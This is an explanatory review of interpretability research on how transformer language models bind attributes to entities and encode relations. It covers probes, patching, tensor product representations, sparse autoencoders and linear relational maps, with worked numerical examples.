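# How trained transformers represent relations, variable binding and entity tracking

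## Background: entities, relations and how researchers look inside a transformer

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Their designers don't build in a list of the people and things a text mentions, or a table of the links between them, yet the models answer questions that depend on both. Researchers study how this works using texts small enough to control completely. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used texts of this form for their experiments in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* To answer "Bangkok", a model needs both the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and the information that Thailand goes with Bob, not Alice.

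### Stored knowledge and knowledge from the text

The model learned the fact about Bangkok in training. The fact is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, so it is available whatever the text is about. The pairing of Bob with Thailand exists only in this text and would be false if the two names were swapped. As Feng and Steinhardt point out, a model can therefore hold the pairing only in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses the terms "parametric memory" for the weights and "activation memory" for what the model carries along while it processes a text.

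Models also use different mechanisms to recall a fact and to retrieve it from the prompt. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked models for the capital of Poland, with and without the answer in the prompt, and decoded the model's provisional answer after every layer. Without the answer in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium's top candidate was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. With the answer in the prompt, "Warsaw" was the top candidate from layer 16, and "Poland" never led before it.

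They then deleted feed-forward layers (one of the two main parts of a transformer layer) from the top down. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, deleting 24 of them lowered accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the answer was not in the prompt, and by 17% when it was. These figures are weaker evidence about facts than they look, because they come from a task on the colours of objects, where the "missing" answer was only a capitalised form of a word in the prompt. But on the task about capital cities, accuracy also fell more when the answer was not in the prompt, in all the models Merullo and colleagues tested.

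When the context contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often ignores the context, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. This is one good reason to experiment on invented people such as Alice and Bob, since the training data has no information about where they live.

### Entities, relations, binding, tracking and variables

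An entity is something a text refers to, such as a person, a country or a box. An attribute is a property of an entity, such as the city where a person lives. In the example, the country word serves as the attribute because the name of the city never appears.

A relation is a link of a given kind between a subject and an object, usually written as a triple such as (Bangkok, capital of, Thailand). Representing a relation requires more than representing the subject and the object. The kind of link matters because Bangkok is also related to Thailand in other ways, such as being located there, and the order matters because (Thailand, capital of, Bangkok) is false.

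Binding means representing that an attribute belongs to a particular entity and not to another one in the same text. If the text mentions only Alice and her country, binding is hardly needed, since a model could answer every question with that country. Once the text also mentions Bob and his country, a list of what it mentions (Alice, Bob, France, Thailand) is not enough, because the list would be the same if the two countries were swapped.

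Entity tracking also requires the model to update each entity's attributes as the text reports changes to them. If Bob then moves to the capital of Peru, a model that correctly bound Bob to Thailand but doesn't update that binding will give the wrong answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) makes the same distinction between static binding and updating. A common test, designed by Kim and Schuster and adopted in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), describes the contents of seven boxes and then between one and twelve operations that change them. Boxes that no operation touches need separate scoring, because a model can get them right by copying the opening description.

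A variable is a placeholder that can hold any value, and operations on it work the same way whatever that value is. A model might track boxes or home cities with methods specific to each, but a procedure that uses variables must not depend on their content. In a program with the lines *a = 3* and *b = a*, finding the value of *b* means following references until reaching a number, which programmers call dereferencing.

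### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on the model keeps one vector per token and changes it only by adding to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, organise their whole account of the architecture around it. In each layer the update is

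new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

and after the last layer the model converts the vector of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Because the updates add up, one vector can carry several things at once: at "Bob", say, the name itself, its grammatical role and its place in the text. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory that every layer can read and write.

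Attention moves information between tokens, using many heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, which researchers often study, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. A head computes a query *q* from the vector of the current token, and a key *k* and a value *v* from the vector of each token it may read. The score of token *j* for the current token *i* is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The match between query and key therefore determines which tokens the head draws information from, and the values determine what that information is. At the end of the question about Bob, a useful head would have a query that matches the key at "Thailand" and would retrieve a value containing Thailand. Explaining why the query should match that key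 rather than the one at "France" is a simple case of the binding problem.

A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the original vector. Many researchers treat these layers as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the content associated with them.

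Attention helps models recall facts as well as use context, though. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied completions such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. Early feed-forward layers added many related attributes to the representation of the subject's last token, and attention heads in higher layers then extracted the right one. Blocking attention from the prompt's final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

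A token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The vector at "Alice" can therefore contain nothing about France, which comes later in the sentence, while the vector at "France" can contain something about Alice. The model also computes its vectors for both statements before the question arrives, so whatever those vectors contain about who goes with which country cannot depend on which person the question concerns.

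### What "not built in" means

A conventional computer binds variables by address. A variable's name points to the memory location that holds its value, and the same program runs on any value, as Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) explain in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Some neural networks are designed with a comparable device. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes one, EntNet, which has an external memory for the entities in a text. A standard transformer has no component specifically for variables, relations or entities, a point that *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (2022) makes about GPT-2 and GPT-3.

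A transformer does have general-purpose mechanisms that could support binding. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) attributes ordinary networks' trouble with binding to their architecture and weights, which largely determine which information goes where and are fixed once training ends. Attention makes this routing more flexible. Although the matrices that produce queries and keys are fixed, the resulting attention pattern depends on the text. Wu and colleagues add that heads can learn to write to one part of the residual stream and read from another, which is roughly what an addressable memory requires. Whether trained transformers use these mechanisms for binding is an empirical question that takes care to answer.

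### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's vectors while the model stays unchanged. For the example, researchers could generate thousands of two-person texts, record the vector at the end of each question after the tenth layer, and train a classifier to predict the country of the person in the question. If it succeeds on new texts, the country can be read from the vector at that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio's 2017 work with establishing the method.

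A probe's accuracy can overstate or understate what a model represents. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. To check for this, researchers use control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they assign random labels to words and test whether the same probe learns those too. Easy test cases can also inflate the score. In 2021 Li and colleagues reported that a linear probe could decode the states of entities from a model's vectors, but most of that accuracy later turned out to rest on trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026). When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot read.

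### Patching and path patching

Patching replaces a vector in one run of a model with the corresponding vector from another run. Suppose a second text places Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Egypt. The experimenter runs the model on both texts, copies the vectors at "Egypt" from all layers over those at "Thailand", leaves the first text's other vectors as they were, and asks where Bob lives. If the model now answers Cairo, the vectors at that word carry the country it reports for Bob. If it still answers Bangkok, it gets the country from somewhere else. Feng and Steinhardt used this swap to arrive at the idea of a tag shared by an entity and its attribute.

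A patch reveals only what depends on the difference between the two texts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Replacing Thailand with Egypt traces the country's identity. To trace the pairing, the second text should keep the same names and countries but swap which name goes with which country. But in sentences of this form, the swap also changes the order of the names or of the countries.

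The direction of copying also matters. Copying a vector from a run with the right answer into one with a wrong answer tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each do a job alone, restoring either repairs the output, but breaking only one changes nothing. If the job takes both heads, breaking either one damages the output, but restoring only one does not repair it. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of measure and of altered text can also lead to different conclusions.

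An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching sends the replacement only along chosen paths, which separates a component's direct effect from its effect through other components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They first replaced each head's output, only on its direct path to the final scores, with its output on sentences with unrelated names. This revealed a few late heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it. They then patched the paths into those heads' queries and found four earlier heads that steer them away from "John". Working backwards, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads. It included backup heads that copy the name only when an experimenter disables the usual ones, so a trained model can contain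 more than one head able to do the same job.

In the Alice and Bob example, path patching would distinguish a head that moves the representation of Thailand to the end of the question from a head that only helps determine where another head attends.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths and used it to measure how much an explanation leaves out. They tested the standard account of how a two-layer model continues a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding more paths raised this to 48.6%, which suggests that an account of a circuit can be correct but still leave about half of the behaviour unexplained.

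### Information that is present and information that is used

Probes can show that information is present in a model, but interventions such as patching are needed to show that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream (a correlation of 0.67), yet deleting the directions the probe relied on did not lower those models' accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 0.014. Further tests indicated that the depth information is not entirely unused, because it helps to compute where attention goes.

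In a full language model, a direction's effect on the answer is more a matter of degree. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked a 36-layer Qwen model which continent a country is in, and looked for a direction in its vectors that separates questions about two countries, such as Kenya and China. The direction identified the right country on all 96 test questions at every layer, but editing it affected the answers more than random edits of the same size only from layer 28 onwards. At layer 32, deleting the component along this direction left all 96 answers correct, with a smaller margin. Reversing the component changed 15 answers, and replacing the whole vector with the one from the other country's question changed all 96. This suggests that the direction influences the answer, but that much of the other information in the vector matters too.

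Vectors can also influence a model's output when a probe decodes the relevant information from them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects, where the vectors of image patches containing objects influence the count but a probe decodes it poorly from them. In the final layers, a probe decodes the count accurately from the same patches, but changing their vectors no longer affects the output.

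## Ways a vector could encode which attribute belongs to which entity

Suppose a network has to store a scene with a red square and a blue circle in a single vector. Give each of the four features its own unit vector, at right angles to the others:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), square = (0, 0, 1, 0), circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The simplest way to store the scene is to add up its features. The red square contributes (1, 0, 1, 0), the blue circle contributes (0, 1, 0, 1), and the total is (1, 1, 1, 1). In a scene with a blue square and a red circle, the contributions are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and the total is again (1, 1, 1, 1). Both scenes produce the same vector, so no later layer or probe can tell them apart. Longer vectors don't help, because the order in which features are added doesn't change the sum.

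Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point by contrasting a duck perched on a capybara with a capybara perched on a duck. A solution must either make an item's contribution depend on what it is paired with, or keep the items in separate vectors.

### One feature for each combination

The network could use a conjunctive code, with one direction each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, and none for colours or shapes alone. A scene with a red square and a blue circle is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a scene with a red circle and a blue square is (0, 1, 1, 0). This completely solves the binding problem for the combinations the code includes.

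The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 features instead of 20. With ten sizes as well, the number is 1,000 instead of 30. For texts about who lives where, 1,000 names and 200 countries make 200,000 pairs.

A vector may have room for a separate feature for each combination of attribute and entity, because it can hold more feature directions than it has dimensions if the directions are nearly at right angles and few are active at once (superposition). Learning is a bigger obstacle than space, because a feature for "red square" doesn't help the network represent a red hexagon if it has never encountered one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider it unlikely that language models work this way, since a model would have to learn a separate vector for every word in every position.

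### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to compute the combinations instead of storing them. His tensor product representation divides a structure into roles (the places in it) and fillers (what occupies them). In the example, let the shapes be the roles and the colours the fillers. To bind red to square, multiply every entry of the red vector by every entry of the square vector and arrange the products in a matrix, written red squareᵀ. The scene is the sum of the matrices for its pairs. With the four-entry vectors above, each matrix has 16 cells, but only four of them can differ from zero. For the red square and blue circle they are:

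| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 |

For the blue square and red circle they are:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 0 |

To find the colour of the square, multiply the matrix by the square vector:

(red squareᵀ + blue circleᵀ) square = red × 1 + blue × 0 = red

The same step applied to the second matrix gives blue. Smolensky's term for this is unbinding.

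In this example, each of the four cells stands for one combination, so the tensor product works like a conjunctive code. The two differ when the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are things to represent. If 50 numbers describe a person and 20 describe a country, the tensor product has 1,000 cells, rather than the 200,000 that a conjunctive code would need. The same multiplication also binds any person to any country, including pairs the network has never seen.

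Short vectors cannot all be at right angles, which causes some interference. Suppose the two shapes have the vectors square = (1, 0) and circle = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the first scene by the square vector now gives red + 0.6 blue. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead removes the blue, since the product of this vector with square is 1 and with circle is 0. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that such an unbinding vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. The vectors for 1,000 people in 50 dimensions can't be linearly independent, but McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be accurate in practice.

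A more obvious difficulty is size, because the product of two vectors of length *d* has *d*² entries. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries per token, the product of two such vectors would have about 16.8 million. Nesting makes this worse. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, cite an estimate by the psychologist Gary Marcus that a structure with five levels would take around ten million nodes. One remedy is to compress the product back to length *d*, for example with circular convolution. Unbinding then returns the filler plus noise, and the noise grows as more pairs share the vector.

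Another remedy is to give each place in the structure its own matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as writing to slots. With two matrices *A* and *B*, the first scene becomes

*A*(red + square) + *B*(blue + circle)

and swapping the colours changes the vector by (*A* − *B*)(blue − red), which is not zero unless the two matrices treat the colours alike. The result still has length *d*. Attention does something similar, since each head multiplies what it reads by its own matrices before adding it to the residual stream, although nothing guarantees that different heads write to well-separated slots. Mathematically this is a compressed tensor product, because fixing the role in a tensor product leaves a matrix that acts on the filler.

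### Tags and pointers

A cheaper idea is to add a tag to each item and give the same tag to items that belong together. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be two tag vectors. If the network adds everything into one vector, the first scene is

(red + *t*₁) + (square + *t*₁) + (blue + *t*₂) + (circle + *t*₂)

and the second is

(blue + *t*₁) + (square + *t*₁) + (red + *t*₂) + (circle + *t*₂)

Both equal red + blue + square + circle + 2*t*₁ + 2*t*₂. The tags don't help, because the total doesn't show which tag came with which colour.

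A transformer, however, keeps a separate vector for each token. In the first scene the vector at "red" is red + *t*₁ and the vector at "blue" is blue + *t*₂, while in the second scene they are red + *t*₂ and blue + *t*₁. To find the square's colour, the model can look up the token for the square, read its tag *t*₁, and search for a colour with the same tag. If the tags are unit vectors at right angles to everything else, the score for "red" in the first scene is (red + *t*₁) · *t*₁ = 1 and the score for "blue" is 0. The square also scores 1, so the search has to be limited to colours.

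Feng and Steinhardt proposed a slightly more general formula for language models, and their interventions support it. The vector at the *k*-th entity *e* is *f*ᴇ(*e*) + *b*ᴇ(*k*), and the vector at its attribute *a* is *f*ᴀ(*a*) + *b*ᴀ(*k*). The tags *b*ᴇ(*k*) and *b*ᴀ(*k*) can differ as long as the model can match them. Addition preserves the pairing here only because each token keeps its own vector. If an attention head averaged evenly over all four tokens, its output would lose the pairing again.

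A pointer is a reference to the place where the information is. In "red square, blue circle", the vector at "square" could be square + *A p*₁, where *p*₁ encodes the position of the first colour word and *A* marks that position as a reference rather than the square's own location. If the colours swap places, the pointer stays the same, but an attention head that follows it now retrieves blue. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a circuit in a language model that seems to work this way. Like tags, pointers rely on separate tokens, so adding up the vectors of all the tokens would destroy the pairing.

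### The assumption that features are directions

Much of the research on the insides of language models starts from the assumption that a vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ

Each *v* is a direction for one feature, each *a* is the strength of that feature, and most of the strengths are zero. This is the most common form of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that many take the hypothesis for granted to justify their methods. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because showing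 that one feature in one model is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

The main tool built on this assumption is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a model's vectors from a few of them. It is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions. The directions used for a vector form a list of active features, which often have readable meanings. If those features are red, blue, square and circle, the list doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape, which is the problem this section began with.

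Wattenberg and Viégas worked out what an autoencoder's dictionary would contain if the model did bind attributes to entities. With two matrix slots, every concept would appear twice, as *v* and as *Av*, and nothing in the dictionary would link these duplicates, which they call echo features. With compressed tensor products, *m* concepts could produce up to *m*² directions, and many of the pairs would be too rare for the autoencoder to learn. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to have a feature while "inspiring architecture" is not. Tags could be even harder to find. A tag only has to match another tag, so its direction might have no meaning of its own and might even differ from text to text.

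These were conjectures from idealised cases, and later work on autoencoders supports part of them. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first and found that many features broke down into combinations of simpler ones. The training penalty is one reason to expect this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that when a colour and a shape often occur together, one feature for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "red" and "triangle". An autoencoder can therefore learn a conjunctive code from a model that doesn't use one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues more generally that such results reflect the autoencoder's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

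Without a feature for the combination, a purely additive dictionary cannot distinguish it from its parts merely occurring together. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which such a dictionary must represent either with a feature for the company or with its features for "star" and "coffee". Active features also do not simply accumulate as words are combined. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active for the noun alone, even when the two are compatible.

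Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested binding directly, using sentences such as those in which a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. Their dictionary had one direction for each word in the vocabulary, the one that on average raises that word's score in the output. They approximated the vector at the end of the sentence with up to 16 of these directions and trained probes to tell whether a given person was acting or acted upon, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

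| Source of the information | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| What the word directions leave out | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random directions, equal in number | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Word directions | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The word directions therefore contained less information about who did what than random directions did. This doesn't show that the full vector has a general direction for "the one acting", because the probes were trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns. With a new pair, accuracy from the full vector fell to 0.283, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up of the probe.

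The word directions can matter for binding. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, deleting the ten most active ones at the person's token lowered accuracy on questions about who did what from 0.990 to 0.740, but did much less harm on a recall task used for comparison. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding.

### Directions for pairs and directions for tags

This counts against reading a vector as a list of separate concepts, but not against the linear representation hypothesis. The formula does not require a feature to be a colour or a shape, so a direction can also represent "red square" or a tag. If the tag *t*₁ is active at both "red" and "square", comparing the two tokens' lists of active features is enough to recover the pair. A catalogue of features for single tokens does not provide this comparison.

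Some evidence suggests that autoencoders find directions related to binding. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on a large share of tokens, which researchers had suspected were artefacts of training. They found that some relate to tracking position and others to binding in context. If so, these directions fit the linear part of the assumption but not the sparse part.

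The clearest example of directions for pairs comes from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its vectors with 99% accuracy. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a piece of the player to move or hold an opponent's piece, so the probes use 192 directions, one for each pair of square and state. This makes the code conjunctive, at least as measured by these probes.

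Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the 192 independent directions with a probe that combines a vector of 52 numbers for each square with a vector of two numbers for each state. It also reached 99%, with 57.5% of the parameters. Compressing the original probes to the same number of parameters gave 85%, so the saving comes from the structure and not only from redundancy. Squares close together on the board tended to have similar vectors, more so than in two control conditions.

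Editing along the linear directions changes the model's predicted moves as it should, and editing through the tensor product works about equally well. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. They do not claim that the model computes tensor products or keeps separate spaces for squares and colours.

Zhang and McCoy worked in the other direction and reached a similar result for language models. They fitted a tensor product to the vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". From it they calculated a dictionary with one feature per pair of word and role, such as "actor as subject", without training an autoencoder. In three language models, a feature was more active on a sentence with its pair than on one without it in 95% to 99.9% of comparisons. Ordinary trained autoencoders scored 94% to 98%. A dictionary of seemingly unrelated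 features can therefore come from a small set of shared words and roles.

### Tensor products in language models

The broadest test so far is that of McCoy and colleagues, who fitted the equation

*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

to the vectors of trained networks. Here ⊗ is the tensor product of a filler and a role, and *W* and *b* compress the result to the model's own size. They then replaced the network's vectors with those from the equation and checked whether the output stayed the same.

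The experiments in seven language models began with the vector at the full stop after sentences like "The spy helped the poet." A separate decoder reconstructed the whole sentence from that one vector without error, and did equally well with the vector from the equation. By the argument above, a plain sum of words and tags cannot explain this, since it would be the same for "The poet helped the spy." But the decoder was a new network, so the result leaves open whether the language models themselves use the information.

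The experiments used one model, GPT-OSS-20b, and six tasks in arithmetic, logic, grammar and the execution of short Python programs. Replacing the vectors for the input at every layer lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points. The experiments also edited single bindings by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. When such an edit moved a letter from one Python list to another, the model answered 95% of the time as if the program itself had been changed. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

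A conjunctive code could pass some of these tests, because the equation can fit a separate vector for each combination. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld certain pairs while fitting the equation, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the model's vectors for different pairs were unrelated, the equation could do no better on *n* unseen pairs than assigning the leftover words to the leftover places at random, which succeeds once in *n*! attempts, or one in six for three pairs. It did substantially better than this in every task except arithmetic, which is good evidence that the model builds at least some bindings from reusable parts.

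A good fit is weaker evidence for tensor products in particular. Circular convolution and the other classic schemes for binding by multiplication are special cases of the same equation, so the fit does not show which scheme the model uses. The experimenters also have to choose the roles in advance, and in Zhang and McCoy's experiments the fit left up to 40% of the variance in the language models' vectors unexplained.

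The identity of a word seems to stay mostly in the vectors at its own token, while information about its role spreads to the vectors at later tokens. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word with another in GPT-OSS-20b, editing only the vectors at that word worked almost as well as editing every vector that should change according to the equation. When they moved a word to a different role, editing only that word's vectors worked much less well.

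## Factual relations as linear maps

A tensor product records a pair by combining its two members in one vector. For facts that hold in every text, such as which city is the capital of which country, a network can instead represent the relation as an operation on vectors. The operation that turns the vector for France into the vector for Paris should also turn Thailand's into Bangkok's. The simplest such operation is multiplication by a matrix.

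### Relations as learned matrices

*Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) introduced linear relational embedding, a method that learns a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation. Training adjusts both until, for each known subject-relation-object triple, multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives a vector closer to the object's vector than to any other concept's.

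Paccanaro and Hinton's first example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", with the count returning to 0 after 9. If the digits are placed in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. It moves 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. When they trained their method on 70 of the 90 possible triples, it found an equivalent solution, with the digits in a different order around the circle, and completed all 90 correctly.

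Training can't simply minimise the distance between the result and the right answer, because setting every vector to zero would do that perfectly. Instead, the method maximises the probability of the right object *b* among all concepts *v*, given subject *a* and relation matrix *R*:

P(*b*) = exp(−‖*Ra* − *b*‖²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖*Ra* − *v*‖²)

This rewards a result for being near the right answer and far from the others.

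A harder test used two family trees with 24 people, 12 relations such as "father" and "aunt", and 112 triples. With only three numbers per person, the method completed all 12 triples that Paccanaro and Hinton had withheld from training. It also identified both aunts of a boy called Colin when neither fact was in the training data, so it must have learned the meaning of "aunt" and the three people's places in the tree from the other triples. Earlier neural networks typically made one or two errors with only four triples withheld.

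Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, also added new items to a trained system. They trained it on the numbers 1 to 15 without 10, then gave it the single triple (10, +1, 11). From this triple, the system learned to place 10 correctly and answered every other question about it. Learning a new relation took four to six triples even in this simple task, because a relation is a matrix, which has many more entries than the vector for an item.

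On a larger family tree, most of the errors on withheld triples occurred because the system treated "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton attributed this to the lack of an explicit mechanism for variable binding. Excluding the man himself requires comparing the answer with the person in the question, which multiplying by a matrix does not do.

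### Deriving a matrix from a language model

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that for many relations, language models trained only to predict text behave roughly as if they had a matrix for each.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the vector at the last token of the name after some middle layer, and let *o* be the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the model computes *o* as a function *F* of *s*. *F* spans many layers of attention and feed-forward computation, so there is no reason to expect it to be linear.

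Any smooth function is approximately linear close to a given point, however. If one entry of *s* changes slightly, each entry of *o* changes at some rate, and the table of all these rates is the Jacobian, *J*. Near a known subject *s*₀,

*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Js* + (*F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀)

The right-hand side is a matrix times *s*, plus a constant offset, so the map is affine rather than strictly linear. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that the offset is one difference from the original linear relational embedding.

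So far this holds only near one subject. The interesting possibility is that one matrix works for all the subjects of a relation. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed the Jacobian and the offset for eight examples and averaged them:

*W* = average of *J*ᵢ

*b* = average of *F*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Each of the eight prompts began with the other seven facts, so that the model would give the right kind of answer. The procedure involves no training because *W* and *b* come directly from the model's derivatives.

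One correction remained. The matrix *W* gets the direction of change about right but underestimates its size. Between pairs of athletes, for example, the model's output changed about 2.5 times as much as *W* predicted, and for capital cities the ratio was about 4.2. Hernandez and colleagues suspect layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors inside the transformer and so discards information about their size. They multiplied *W* by a constant β, which they set once for each model (2.25 for GPT-J):

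prediction = β*Ws* + *b*

### A small example

The numbers here are invented, and the vectors have two entries where a real model's have thousands. Suppose the first entry of *o* is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar". Two trumpeters serve as the examples:

| | *s* | *F*(*s*) | Rows of *J* | *F*(*s*) − *Js* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (1, 3) | (7, 2) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
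| Louis Armstrong | (1, 1) | (7, 4) | (0, 1) and (3, 0) | (6, 1) |

Averaging gives a matrix *W* with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the offset *b* = (5, 1).

Suppose a new subject, the guitarist Cat Stevens, has *s* = (2, 1), and the full model produces (5, 8) for him, which means "guitar". Multiplying his vector by *W* gives (1, 4). With β = 1 the prediction is (1, 4) + (5, 1) = (6, 5), which means "trumpet". With β = 2 it is (2, 8) + (5, 1) = (7, 9), which matches the model's top word, "guitar", though the scores still differ.

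The offset favours "trumpet" by four points because both examples were trumpeters, and without β the contribution from Stevens himself is too small to outweigh it. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain the need for β in much the same way: without it, the part of the prediction that all subjects share dominates, and the map returns nearly the same object for everyone. (In their version of the formula, β also scales part of the offset.)

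### How well the maps predict the model

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Of these, 26 were factual, eight concerned common sense (the colour of a fruit), six concerned language (the past tense of a verb) and seven concerned social bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation). They tested only facts that the model completed correctly, which was about half of the total for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

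The main measure was faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top word matches the model's. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations. It averaged 59% across relations, compared with 43% without the correction by β. Setting β to zero left only the offset, which gives every subject of a relation the same answer, and the average fell to 17%.

The averages hide large differences. In the table below, the second column gives the number of different answers in the dataset, and the last column comes from an editing test explained later.

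| Relation (GPT-J) | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender associated with an occupation | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Country of a city | 21 | 44% | 89% |
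| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

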